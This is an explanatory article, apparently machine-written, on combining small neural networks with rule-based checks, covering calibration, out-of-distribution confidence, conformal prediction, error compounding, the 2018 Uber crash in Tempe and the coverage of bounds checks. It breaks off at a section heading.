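# Small neural networks combined with rule-based expert systems: how deterministic checks catch errors, and their limits

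## What the combination is and why it is proposed

A program that combines a neural network with a rule-based expert system uses the network to turn messy input, such as a photograph, a sound or a scanned form, into a short answer. Hand-written rules then check whether the answer is plausible and work out what follows from it. The rules are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result. Engineers have built such hybrids since at least 1990 for jobs where the input is too varied for rules alone and acting on an unchecked wrong answer could do too much harm. In one version of the design, each network is small and has a single narrow task, and the program uses its answer only after the answer passes the rules.

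### The parts

A neural network is a long formula. It multiplies the input numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple function, and repeats this through several layers. A training program sets the weights by running the network on examples with known answers, measuring how far off each output is, and repeatedly shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody writes down what a needle looks like, and whatever the network learns about needles is stored in the weights, which are hard to read.

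A classifier is a program, here usually a neural network, that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Mutonkole, Ajayi and Isafiade (2026), in *Digitization of Analogue Gauges using Computer Vision*, trained one to read pressure gauges. Their network, a standard design called ResNet18, assigns a picture of a dial to one of eleven classes, the whole-bar readings from 0 to 10. (A bar is roughly atmospheric pressure at sea level.) It reached 97.3% accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because all 1,848 images came from three pictures of gauges, and the team made the altered copies before splitting the images into training and validation sets. Accuracy on a fourth dial design might be much lower.

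A small network has one narrow task and is small enough for engineers to test on its own, and sometimes to verify mathematically. However, a smaller network can be less accurate. *Learning to Read Analog Gauges from Synthetic Data* (2023) tested two networks on 18 gauges at an industrial site, many of them behind dusty, tinted or cracked glass. The larger network read all 18 to within 2% of the scale or two tick marks, and the smaller one read 14 that accurately.

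An expert system uses if-then rules that people write from a specialist's knowledge, rather than training. These rules form the rule base. The program also holds a list of facts about the case at hand. When the facts satisfy a rule's conditions, an inference engine fires the rule and adds its conclusion to the facts, which may satisfy the conditions of another rule. This continues until nothing more follows. For example, the rule "if the pressure is above 8 bar and the pump is running, advise stopping the pump" fires when the pressure is 8.4 bar and the pump is running, and the program can print the rule for an operator who wants the reason. Expert systems spread widely in the 1980s and then faded, partly because, as Bloomfield and Rushby recall in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete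 together.

In *A Way to Incorporate Neural Networks into Expert Systems*, Franek and Bruha describe neural networks as very good at imprecise recognition but poor at higher-level reasoning, and expert systems as nearly the reverse.

An early working hybrid came from the Eaton Corporation, whose equipment tested truck brakes and drew five kinds of graph. A trained expert could interpret the graphs, but the field staff could not learn to in any reasonable time. *Cooperating Artificial Neural and Knowledge-Based Systems in a Truck Fleet Brake-Balance Application* (Smith, 1990) describes a system that interpreted them instead. Five tiny networks each classified one kind of graph as good or bad. An expert system with about 40 rules combined the five classifications with facts that a technician had typed in, corrected isolated classifications that did not fit, and recommended a repair. The networks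 were right on 88% to 92% of the graphs. Smith had decided in advance to accept about 90%, because the five tests overlapped and the rules would cross-check the results. The expert system was right every time when it received valid classifications, so its 100% accuracy applies to the rules alone and does not directly measure how well the networks and rules worked together.

Glue logic is the ordinary code that joins a network to the rules. It turns one component's output into another's input and keeps track of units, thresholds, timing and past values. The checker tests outputs while the system runs. It uses plausibility checks, which determine whether an output is consistent with other data, with physical law or with the rules of the domain. The simplest kind is a bounds check, which requires a value, or its rate of change, to lie within fixed limits. When a check fails, the fallback takes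 over and may withhold the answer, switch to a simpler method or call a person. The rule layer is all the hand-written logic downstream of the networks, including the checks, the rule base and the fallback.

### One gauge reading, step by step

Suppose a camera photographs a tank's pressure gauge once a second. A network reads the dial and outputs a number. Glue logic attaches the unit and the time and passes the reading to a checker with two rules. The reading must be between 0 and 10 bar, the range of the dial. It must also not have changed by more than 1 bar per second since the last accepted reading, because the pressure in the tank cannot change faster than that. If either rule fails, the fallback holds the last accepted value and calls an operator. If both pass, the reading becomes a fact for the rule base, which contains the pump rule above.

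| Time | True pressure | Network's reading | Checks | Value the rule base receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.0 bar | 6.0 bar | both pass | 6.0 bar |
| 1 s | 6.0 bar | 60.0 bar | both fail | 6.0 bar (held), operator called |
| 2 s | 6.0 bar | 6.0 bar | both pass | 6.0 bar |
| 3 s | 6.0 bar | 6.9 bar | both pass | 6.9 bar |

The reading of 60 is a realistic mistake. A reader that loses decimal points takes a dial marked 2.5, 5.0, 7.5 and 10.0 for one marked 25, 50, 75 and 100, and every reading comes out ten times too high. *Under pressure* (Reitsma, Keller and colleagues, 2024) describes a gauge reader whose text recogniser missed decimal points. Its networks find the dial, notches, needle and printed numbers, and a geometric calculation turns these into a reading. When the text stage recognised at least two printed numbers correctly, the average error on front-view images was 1.15%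 of the scale. Over all the front-view images that produced a reading, it was 444%, or 44 bar on a 10-bar dial. Two points on the same scale cannot differ by more than 100% of it, so at least some of those readings lay far off the dial, where a range check would reject them.

At three seconds the network is wrong by 0.9 bar and nothing happens. The reading is on the dial and close to the previous one, and the rule base takes 6.9 for the truth. Small slips like this are ordinary. Most of the mistakes that Mutonkole and colleagues found in ResNet18 fell between neighbouring classes, a 5 for a 6 or an 8 for a 9. Those classes lie exactly 1 bar apart, so a slip from one to the next satisfies a limit of 1 bar per second. (The range check is idle with that network anyway, since it has no class for 60.)

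The checks also miss a worse error, in which the network's reading stays constant while the pressure changes. If the pressure climbs from 6 to 9 bar over half a minute while the network keeps outputting 6.0, both checks pass every time, because a constant value never leaves the range or changes too fast. The pump rule never fires, and nobody calls the operator. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of failure when they filmed three instruments with moving pointers and asked four large models from OpenAI and Google for readings. Some outputs stayed flat while the pointer moved, and others held still and then jumped. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking met the pass mark, and only on one instrument. Newer models have come out since and may do better, but these two checks still cannot distinguish a steady pressure from a stuck reading.

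### Why engineers would build it this way

Much of the case for the design comes from software engineering. Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, makes this case in an article for BCS, the British chartered institute for IT. Engineers can manage large conventional programs because they can verify each part separately, reuse it, and reason about the whole from what the parts do and how they connect. Boiten calls this compositionality and argues that large neural networks lack it. He says their internal structure does not correspond to their functions, so no block of neurons has a job that someone could check against a specification, an explicit statement of what counts as a correct or safe output.

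Nobody can test such a network unit by unit. Testing it whole covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and because the entire network takes part in every answer, there is no sensible measure of how much of it the tests have used. Retraining to fix one error can introduce others anywhere. Boiten concludes that using current AI in serious applications is irresponsible, but he allows some exceptions. He thinks hybrids of symbolic and "intuition-based" AI should be possible, and that current systems can serve as components in limited scopes where "their potentially erroneous outputs can be reliably detected and managed".

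Under this argument, being small helps a network less than it may seem. ResNet18 reading a gauge has no more meaningful parts inside it than a large network has. Nobody can test it exhaustively either, because its input is a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, and at 256 shades per pixel the number of possible images has more than 120,000 digits. Its advantage is its narrow job, which lets engineers say what a right answer is, collect pictures of the conditions the camera will meet, retrain the network without disturbing any other component, and write a check on a single number. Whether that is enough depends on Boiten's word "reliably", and the reading of 6.9 shows how hard that standard is to meet.

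Bloomfield and Rushby treat this choice as part of a broader one between two perspectives. In what they call the trustworthiness perspective, developers work on the AI component itself, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination, until they can justify relying on it. In the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, engineers assume that the component will sometimes be wrong and surround it with guards. These are simpler systems, some of them built and verified by conventional methods, that check the component's behaviour as it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody understands the inside of a trained network well enough to vouch for it, and that testing alone cannot provide the confidence that dangerous systems require.

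One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft under AI control that counts as safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can track the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary, so no one has to understand the AI pilot. The gauge is harder to check this way, because being between 0 and 10 bar is only a small part of what makes a reading correct.

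Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, and real systems, including Smith's, tend to borrow from both. Eaton's 40 rules could handle the remaining errors only once the networks were mostly right.

### The objection from scale

Hand-written knowledge has a poor record in AI, and Sutton (2019) reviews the cases in *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost out to massive search, the method that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go some 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied on human knowledge even less. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features. Each time, the built-in knowledge helped at first but later held the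 work back, while general methods kept improving as computation became cheaper. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (November 2025), Sutton still calls adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "probably a mistake".

Gauge reading shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Mutonkole and colleagues also built a reader from hand-written steps that detected edges, fitted a line to the needle, measured its angle and looked up the value. It scored 63.8%, compared with 97.3% for ResNet18. One of the hand-written rules divided the full circle into eleven equal sectors, but pressure dials usually have a gap at the bottom, and this mismatch may account for some of the errors.

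Small networks also seem narrow compared with large ones. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) presents a general model from Google DeepMind that reads round gauges, level indicators and digital displays, counts objects, and judges whether a robot has finished its task. It succeeded on 86% of instrument readings, and on 93% when it could zoom in and run code. The previous version succeeded on 23%. An engineer using small networks needs a separate one, with its own training data and tests, for nearly every kind of instrument, and the general model may improve again before those tests are done.

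Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue for neuro-symbolic AI, the research field that joins neural networks to explicit rules or logic. They argue that purely neural models reason unreliably, but the studies they rely on for this cover language models from 2022 to 2025 and are partly out of date. Their other arguments depend less on how capable current models are. A network computes probabilities over possible answers and can give weight to an answer that violates a known constraint. It performs worse when conditions drift away from its training data. Knowledge that experts already have in explicit form is also awkward to put into a network's weights, whereas a rule states it directly. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, adds that reusing symbolic knowledge and compressing models would avoid the cost of buying ever more computing power.

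Belle and Marcus also point out that several well-known successes are already hybrids. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical proofs, joins a language model to the proof checker Lean. According to Scientific American, the best chess program, Stockfish, also pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. Graesser and Xu's 93% arguably belongs on the list too, since the last seven points came from letting the model zoom and run code, though Belle and Marcus leave open whether a code interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. Belle and Marcus think neuro-symbolic methods are probably necessary but certainly not sufficient, and they warn that a network may fail to obey rules that its developers built into the training objective. That risk is a reason to keep the rules outside the network, where they run on every output.

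Sutton's history is hard to dispute as evidence about which methods perform best, but it is a weaker argument against using rules to check a network's output. A rule that rejects 60 bar doesn't replace the network's reading of the dial, and it stays valid when someone swaps in a better network. The history is a stronger argument against a large rule base, because the more domain knowledge the rules contain, the more someone has to write, maintain and get right. It also counts against keeping the network small. The argument for guards doesn't depend on the network's size, and the same two rules could check the output of a Gemini model.

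Whichever network reads the dial, the value of the rule layer depends on which wrong answers the checks catch and how many get through, as the 6.9 did. It also depends on what anyone can guarantee about the whole system, rather than the rules alone, and on how the rules themselves fail, since people write them.

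## How a network's output becomes a fact that rules can use

The gauge example began with a finished reading, 6.0 or 60.0 bar. A classifier instead outputs a list of scores, one for each class, but a rule such as "if a bicycle is ahead, slow down" needs a label. Glue logic converts the scores into a label in several steps, and each step discards information that the rules cannot recover.

### From scores to a word

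A car's network with four classes might give an object the raw scores 2.0 for bicycle, 1.5 for vehicle, 1.0 for pedestrian and 0 for other. The usual first step is softmax, a formula that turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The share of class k is e^(score of k) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all classes, where e is about 2.718.

| Step | Result | What the step discards |
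|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0 | |
| Softmax | 47%, 29%, 17%, 6% | the overall level of the scores |
| Pick the top class | bicycle | the runners-up and the margin |
| Accept if above 40% | bicycle, accepted | the confidence itself |
| Majority of the last five frames | bicycle | brief changes, and some time |
| Add to the rule base | "object 12 is a bicycle" | any remaining doubt |

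Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so −8, −8.5, −9 and −10 would give the same percentages. This removes any indication that every score was low, which may be a sign that the object resembles none of the classes. Picking only the top class discards more information. The object had a 17% chance of being a pedestrian, which would be enough to make a careful driver slow down, but no rule about pedestrians can fire if the rule base receives only "bicycle". An engineer can pass on all the percentages instead, but then has to write rules that handle them.

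The vote over five frames removes flicker but adds delay. At ten frames a second, a new object takes about 0.3 seconds to get the three votes it needs, and a car at 44 mph covers about 6 metres in that time. In a plain rule base, a fact is either present or absent, so a bicycle detected with 47% confidence triggers the same rules as one detected with 99% confidence.

Glue logic can also lose a measurement's units. Networks tend to train best on inputs of similar size, so glue logic usually rescales measurements before they reach the network, while the people who write the rules think in metres or bars. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the resulting problem the embedding gap. Their example is a small network that steers a car in a cross-wind on a road 6 metres wide. A sensor measures the car's position relative to the centre line, from −4 to 4 metres, and the glue logic adds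 4 and divides by 8 to get a number between 0 and 1. A position of 3.25 metres therefore reaches the network as 0.90625.

When the last two readings are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, the safety rule requires the network's output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, to lie between −1.25 and 1.25. For the scaled inputs, the same rule requires 16 times the current input, minus 8 times the previous input, plus the output, to lie between 2.75 and 5.25. Few road engineers would recognise the rule in this form. The two scales are also easy to mix up, and the mistake is hard to notice. If someone tests the scaled input against the limit of 3.25, every reading passes, because no scaled input is above 1. The Vehicle language lets an engineer write the rule once, in metres, and its compiler works out the scaled version.

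### Whether 90% confidence means 90% correct

A network is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, engineers run the network on labelled examples, group the answers by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap is the expected calibration error, or ECE.

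Softmax percentages add up to 100% whether or not they are calibrated. Research from 2017 onward found that image networks were mostly overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image models with three newer ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on familiar kinds of image. ConvNeXt, a newer model, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time but had a lower ECE of 0.038.

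The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one constant before softmax. Engineers choose the constant using labelled examples. Dividing the bicycle scores by 2 keeps the classes in the same order but lowers the top share from 47% to 36%, so the answer no longer passes the 40% threshold. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

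Temperature scaling works only while the inputs resemble the labelled examples. Hekler and colleagues also tested the models on pictures with 19 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Temperature scaling made the calibration of EVA, another newer model, worse at the two most severe levels, raising the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. The older models became more overconfident as the damage grew. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work that found calibration getting worse under such changes even where accuracy partly held up.

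The gauge reader from Mutonkole and colleagues uses ResNet, one of the older families of models, so overconfidence is its more likely fault. The evidence is mixed, however. On four sets of medical images, some with only about 800 pictures, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which include ResNet, were better calibrated than transformers of any generation. A small network trained on a few thousand pictures of dials is probably more like the networks in that medical study than like models trained on millions of web photographs. Its calibration still has to be measured on pictures from the actual site.

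Even perfect calibration only describes an average. If a network that reads gauges reports 97% confidence on every picture and is right on 97% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help find the 3% it gets wrong.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Softmax divides 100% among the known classes whatever the input is, so if the four-class network receives a picture of a horse, one class may still get a large share. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that confidence measures how clearly an input belongs to one known class rather than another, while detecting unfamiliar inputs requires determining whether the input belongs to any of them. A network that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes the two animals. A familiar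 but ambiguous picture can also get low confidence.

Examining a network's internal features may not reveal that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs and used a standard measure of how far the dogs' internal features were from those of the training pictures. The measure ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar picture about 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Larger models, ensembles and training on examples of outliers did not remove the problem. Li and colleagues accept that alarms based on the network's confidence sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks.

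A confidence threshold can still accept most inputs of a kind the network never saw in training. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object and then showed it pictures of house numbers. Its average confidence was 80% on the house numbers and 95% on photographs of the ten kinds of object. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the object photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

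Hein and colleagues also proved that the problem has no limit in ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Once it is settled which units output zero, the network only multiplies and adds, so each class score is a straight-line function of the input. The possible inputs therefore split into a finite number of regions, each with its own straight-line functions. As an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor α, it moves along a straight line, which can't re-enter a region after leaving it. Because the number of regions is finite, the input eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate keeps increasing its lead over the others.

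For example, suppose the scores of two classes are 2α + 1 and α + 3. At α = 1 the second class leads with 73% confidence. At α = 12 the first class leads with 99.995%, and its confidence keeps rising towards 100%. The theorem covers almost every direction in which an input can grow, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, which hardly ever happens in practice. Temperature scaling only delays the effect, because it divides the growing gap between the scores by a constant. The confidence also eventually exceeds any rejection threshold below 100%.

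Pixels have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues nonetheless scaled up random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. The theorem applies more directly to a network that takes sensor values. If a network trained on pressures in bar receives one in kilopascals, the input is 100 times too large, which is the scaling in the theorem. A range check on the input would catch this error.

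Later work has found ways around the theorem, though with drawbacks. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise, which lowered the average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%. On photographs of other everyday objects, which look much more like the training set, it stayed at 76%. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) added two simple statistical models, one of familiar inputs and one of everything else. As an input moves away from the familiar ones, the combined formula gives more weight to the second model, and the confidence provably falls to an even split among the classes, without changing which class the network chooses.

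Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the fixed weights of the last layer with a range of plausible weights, which reduced the overconfidence. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same researchers noted that such networks can still be overconfident far from the data, and proposed an extension that makes the uncertainty there as high as possible. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives a proof that averaging several ReLU networks does not solve the problem. Many newer networks use smoother functions than ReLU, which the theorem does not cover. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a test of one such function, GELU, in which the output grew without limit on both sides, although theory suggested that it would level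 off on one.

These repairs handle inputs that are far from the training data, but they can miss a thermometer dial shown to a network trained on pressure dials, because the two look similar. Some systems add a separate monitor for unfamiliar inputs, but the monitor can also be wrong.

### Withholding the answer

Accepting only answers above a threshold in effect gives the classifier a "don't know" option. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, describe the benefit as replacing wrong answers, which are unpredictable and hard to handle, with missing ones, which the rest of the system can easily notice. Their monitor, SPROUT, combines many measures of uncertainty to decide whether to accept or reject an answer, and needs no access to the classifier's internals. In tests on 35 datasets with more than 20 classifiers,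 it rejected a significant portion of the wrong answers, and in some cases all of them. The researchers still regard confident errors on unknown inputs as an open problem.

Every threshold also rejects some correct answers. Here is the pattern with invented figures, for a gauge reader that gets 970 of 1,000 pictures right:

| Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Answers accepted | Wrong among those accepted |
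|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) |
| 80% | 18 | 42 | 940 | 12 (1.3%) |
| 95% | 26 | 174 | 800 | 4 (0.5%) |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% prevents eight more errors but withholds 132 more correct readings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each outcome does. If an unnecessary call to an operator does 1 unit of damage and a wrong reading does 50, then accepting an answer with confidence p does 50 × (1 − p) units of damage on average, and withholding it does 1. Accepting does less damage only when p is above 98%.

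The threshold depends on the network being well calibrated. If the answers it gives with 98% confidence are right only 90% of the time, each one it passes on costs 5 on average, and the same threshold loses money. The threshold is also specific to one network, so it may no longer be right after retraining.

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of classes. The engineer takes labelled examples that the network has not trained on, say 99 of them, and records how much confidence the network gave to the true class of each. To get sets that contain the true class 90% of the time, the engineer sorts these numbers from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the threshold. If it is 15%, the glue logic outputs every class with a confidence of at least 15%. The object with 47% for bicycle, 29% for vehicle and 17% for pedestrian becomes the set {bicycle, vehicle, pedestrian}, and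 a rule that slows the car for any possible pedestrian can now fire.

The method works because a new input from the same source as the 99 examples is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of landing in the top 90. This holds even if the network is uncalibrated or inaccurate, but a poor network produces large sets.

The 90% is an average over all inputs. If a tenth of the pictures come from night driving, the sets could contain the true class 94% of the time by day and 60% at night and still meet the target. The guarantee also lapses when new inputs no longer come from the same source as the examples. If an object belongs to none of the four classes, no set can contain its true class. And if the glue logic turns only the single-class sets into facts, the 90% does not apply to those facts. For example, if 70% of the sets contain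 a single class and all the misses are among them, about 14% of the facts are wrong.

### How errors add up

A system made of small networks usually needs several of them to be right at once. If ten modules are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right about 90.4% of the time (0.99^10). For all ten to be right 99% of the time, each must be right about 99.9% of the time. Under the same assumption, the five networks in Smith's brake tester, each right about 90% of the time, would all be right only 59% of the time.

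Modules' errors are not independent when the modules share a camera, a training set or bad weather. All ten modules are right 90% of the time if their errors never coincide and 99% of the time if their errors always coincide, so the 90.4% calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case.

Correlated errors do far more damage where one module is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Two networks that are each wrong 1% of the time are both wrong once in 10,000 inputs if their errors are independent, but once in 100 if they always fail together, for example because of a smear on a shared lens. Majority voting over successive frames has the same weakness. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of being misread, a majority of five is wrong only 0.9% of the time, but a reflection that causes the same error in all five frames makes the majority wrong too.

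A module may also be less accurate in a chain than it was in testing. Engineers usually test a module on clean inputs, but in the finished system it receives the previous module's output, including any mistakes.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the software's recordings. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

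| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
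| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along it. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new, with no known speed. For most of the car's approach, each change of class therefore made the software treat the woman crossing the road as stationary again, although the positions it had stopped using showed her moving.

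Some of these errors came from perception, the part of such software that relies on machine learning, which never classified her as a pedestrian and kept changing the classification. The surrounding logic worked as designed but made those errors much worse. The recordings contain no sensor or system failure. Besides dropping the history, the logic assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still use measured speed to predict that a pedestrian would cross, but only if the class stayed the same long enough, so a correct label in one or two frames would not have been enough.

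Uber had also designed the software to delay braking for one second in an emergency, meaning a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt increase in braking. Uber added the delay because of concerns about false alarms. It gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the human operator time to take over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

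A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the delay mattered less than the lost history. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the design limited how abruptly braking could increase. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. More time was lost in the preceding four seconds, when the software had her position but no usable prediction.

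Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the radars could interfere with each other. The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. It concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limitations, including its trouble classifying and predicting pedestrians who cross mid-block.

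Uber then changed the logic so that an object keeps its earlier positions when its class changes and the software can predict that pedestrians will cross outside crosswalks. It also removed the one-second delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software and reported that this version would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. That version also classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and contained other changes, so the replay doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better logic and how much from better perception.

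### Rules inside the network or outside it

Much can go wrong between the network and the rules, so one alternative is to put the rules inside the network. *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (Lappin, 2025) compares the two approaches. What Lappin calls injective models build rules or symbolic structure into the network or its training data. In federative models, the network and a separate rule system each work in their own way, and an interface passes labels from one to the other. The checked design is closer to the federative kind.

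The injective examples mostly show small gains. Adding grammatical structure to the language model BERT improved accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points on most tasks. In another study, the gain on material unlike the training data was 2 to 5 points. Researchers compared a network that learned logical rules for diagnosing diabetes with other methods only, and not with the same network without the rules. The result for a network that outlines brain aneurysms in scans looks better than Lappin's summary suggests. Its score for overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.916 to 0.968, which removes about 60% of the remaining error.

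Lappin finds the federative examples more promising. In one, a network labels the contents of an image and a logic program learns rules from the labels, for tasks such as judging whether a sudoku grid is valid. This system needed much less training data than purely neural systems and held up better when the researchers rotated the images. In another, a language model translates a planning problem into code for a mathematical solver. With GPT-4o as the translator, the combination did much better than GPT-4o alone, but with Llama 3.1 70B and the same solver it did poorly. Both models are old by now, but the contrast still fits the Tempe record, in that a poor description of the problem limits how useful a sound rule system can be.

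Lappin calls the advantage of federative models a conjecture, and the evidence supports little more than that. The two groups of examples cover different tasks with different baselines, and no study he reviews builds the same system both ways. In the sudoku case, the program learned its rules, whereas people write them in the checked design.

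## Which errors a bounds check catches and which it misses

A check that runs outside the network can use only the network's output and any other data the engineer supplies. It catches a wrong output only if that output lies outside the allowed set, regardless of the size of the error. On the 10-bar dial, the range check rejects a reading of 10.1 when the true pressure is 9.9, but accepts a reading of 2 when the true pressure is 9.

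### Kinds of check

| Kind | Example of a rule | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A reading on this dial lies between 0 and 10 bar | 6 bar when the pressure is 5 |
| Rate of change | The pressure moves by at most 1 bar per second | A reading stuck at 6 bar while the pressure climbs |
| Agreement between fields | An invoice total equals the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount | A wrong date or supplier |
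| Checksum | A fixed formula applied to the digits of a card number gives a multiple of 10 | Two wrong digits whose effects cancel |
| Physical law | The energy leaving part of a power grid does not exceed what enters it plus what its storage releases | Wrong figures that still balance |
| Agreement between sensors | Three sensors of the same quantity differ by less than a set amount | An error common to two of the sensors |

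Documents that contain figures allow many checks between fields, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists several. On a bank statement, each balance should equal the previous one plus credits, minus debits, plus any adjustments. On a payslip, net pay should equal gross pay minus deductions plus additions. Each rule needs a tolerance for rounding and has to follow the document's accounting convention. A failed check shows only that the figures disagree, because the network may have read every figure correctly from an invoice that the supplier added up wrongly.

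These checks also miss errors that change both sides of the sum by the same amount. Suppose an invoice shows a subtotal of 100, tax of 20 and a total of 120, and the network reads this supplier's handwritten 1 as a 7. It outputs 700, 20 and 720. The same misreading adds 600 to both the subtotal and the total, so the numbers still add up and the check passes.

A physical-law check can involve more than an inequality. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) describes one for cars about to crash. A network predicts another vehicle's position, size and heading. A model of how radar reflects off vehicles then calculates the echoes that such a vehicle should produce, and the checker measures how far the received echoes are from the calculated ones. This check can catch a wrong position that a range check would accept because it is ordinary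 for a car.

### Coverage, missed errors and false alarms

Three numbers describe how well a check works with a particular network. The error rate e is the share of outputs that are wrong. The coverage c is the share of those wrong outputs that violate at least one check. The false-alarm rate f is the share of correct outputs that a check rejects. The missed-error rate, meaning the share of all outputs that are wrong and still pass, is then

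e(1 − c).

If a gauge reader is wrong 3% of the time and its checks have a coverage of 60%, 1.2% of all its readings are wrong but accepted. If the false-alarm rate is 2%, the checks also reject 0.97 × 2%, or about 1.9%, of all readings even though they are correct. The checks reject 1.8% of readings that are wrong, so slightly more than half of the alarms are false.

Coverage depends on both the check and the errors the network makes. The range check that catches a lost decimal point does not catch ResNet18's confusions between neighbouring classes. If engineers retrain a network until its most extreme mistakes disappear, the error rate e falls, but coverage c may fall too, because those were the mistakes the checks caught.

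Measuring coverage takes more data than measuring accuracy. A network that is wrong on 1% of 2,000 labelled test pictures makes only 20 errors. Even if the checks catch all 20, the 95% confidence interval for coverage extends down to about 83%.

*FinVerBench* (2026) measured how many planted errors in financial statements a set of hand-written rules could catch. The rules tested 15 accounting relationships, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. Even with a tolerance of 0.01%, they caught only 52.8% of the errors. They raised no false alarms, but only because the researchers had built the clean statements so that all 15 relationships held exactly. Real statements, with rounding and unusual items, would probably trigger some false alarms.

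The verifier caught every error in a figure that links two statements, such as the net income that appears on both the income statement and the cash flow statement, but only 31% of the arithmetic errors, 32% of the errors in magnitude and 14.2% of the errors in comparisons between years. At tight tolerances, detection depended on which figure was wrong, not on the size of the error. The verifier began to miss errors because they were small only once the tolerance reached 1%. If a document reader made a mistake in one statement in 20, with the same mix of errors, about 2.4% of all statements would pass with a mistake in them.

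The verifier also identified the faulty field in only 62.6% of the cases it caught. When a sum doesn't add up, any of its terms could be wrong, so a failed check usually can't supply the right value.

### A card number and a speed sign

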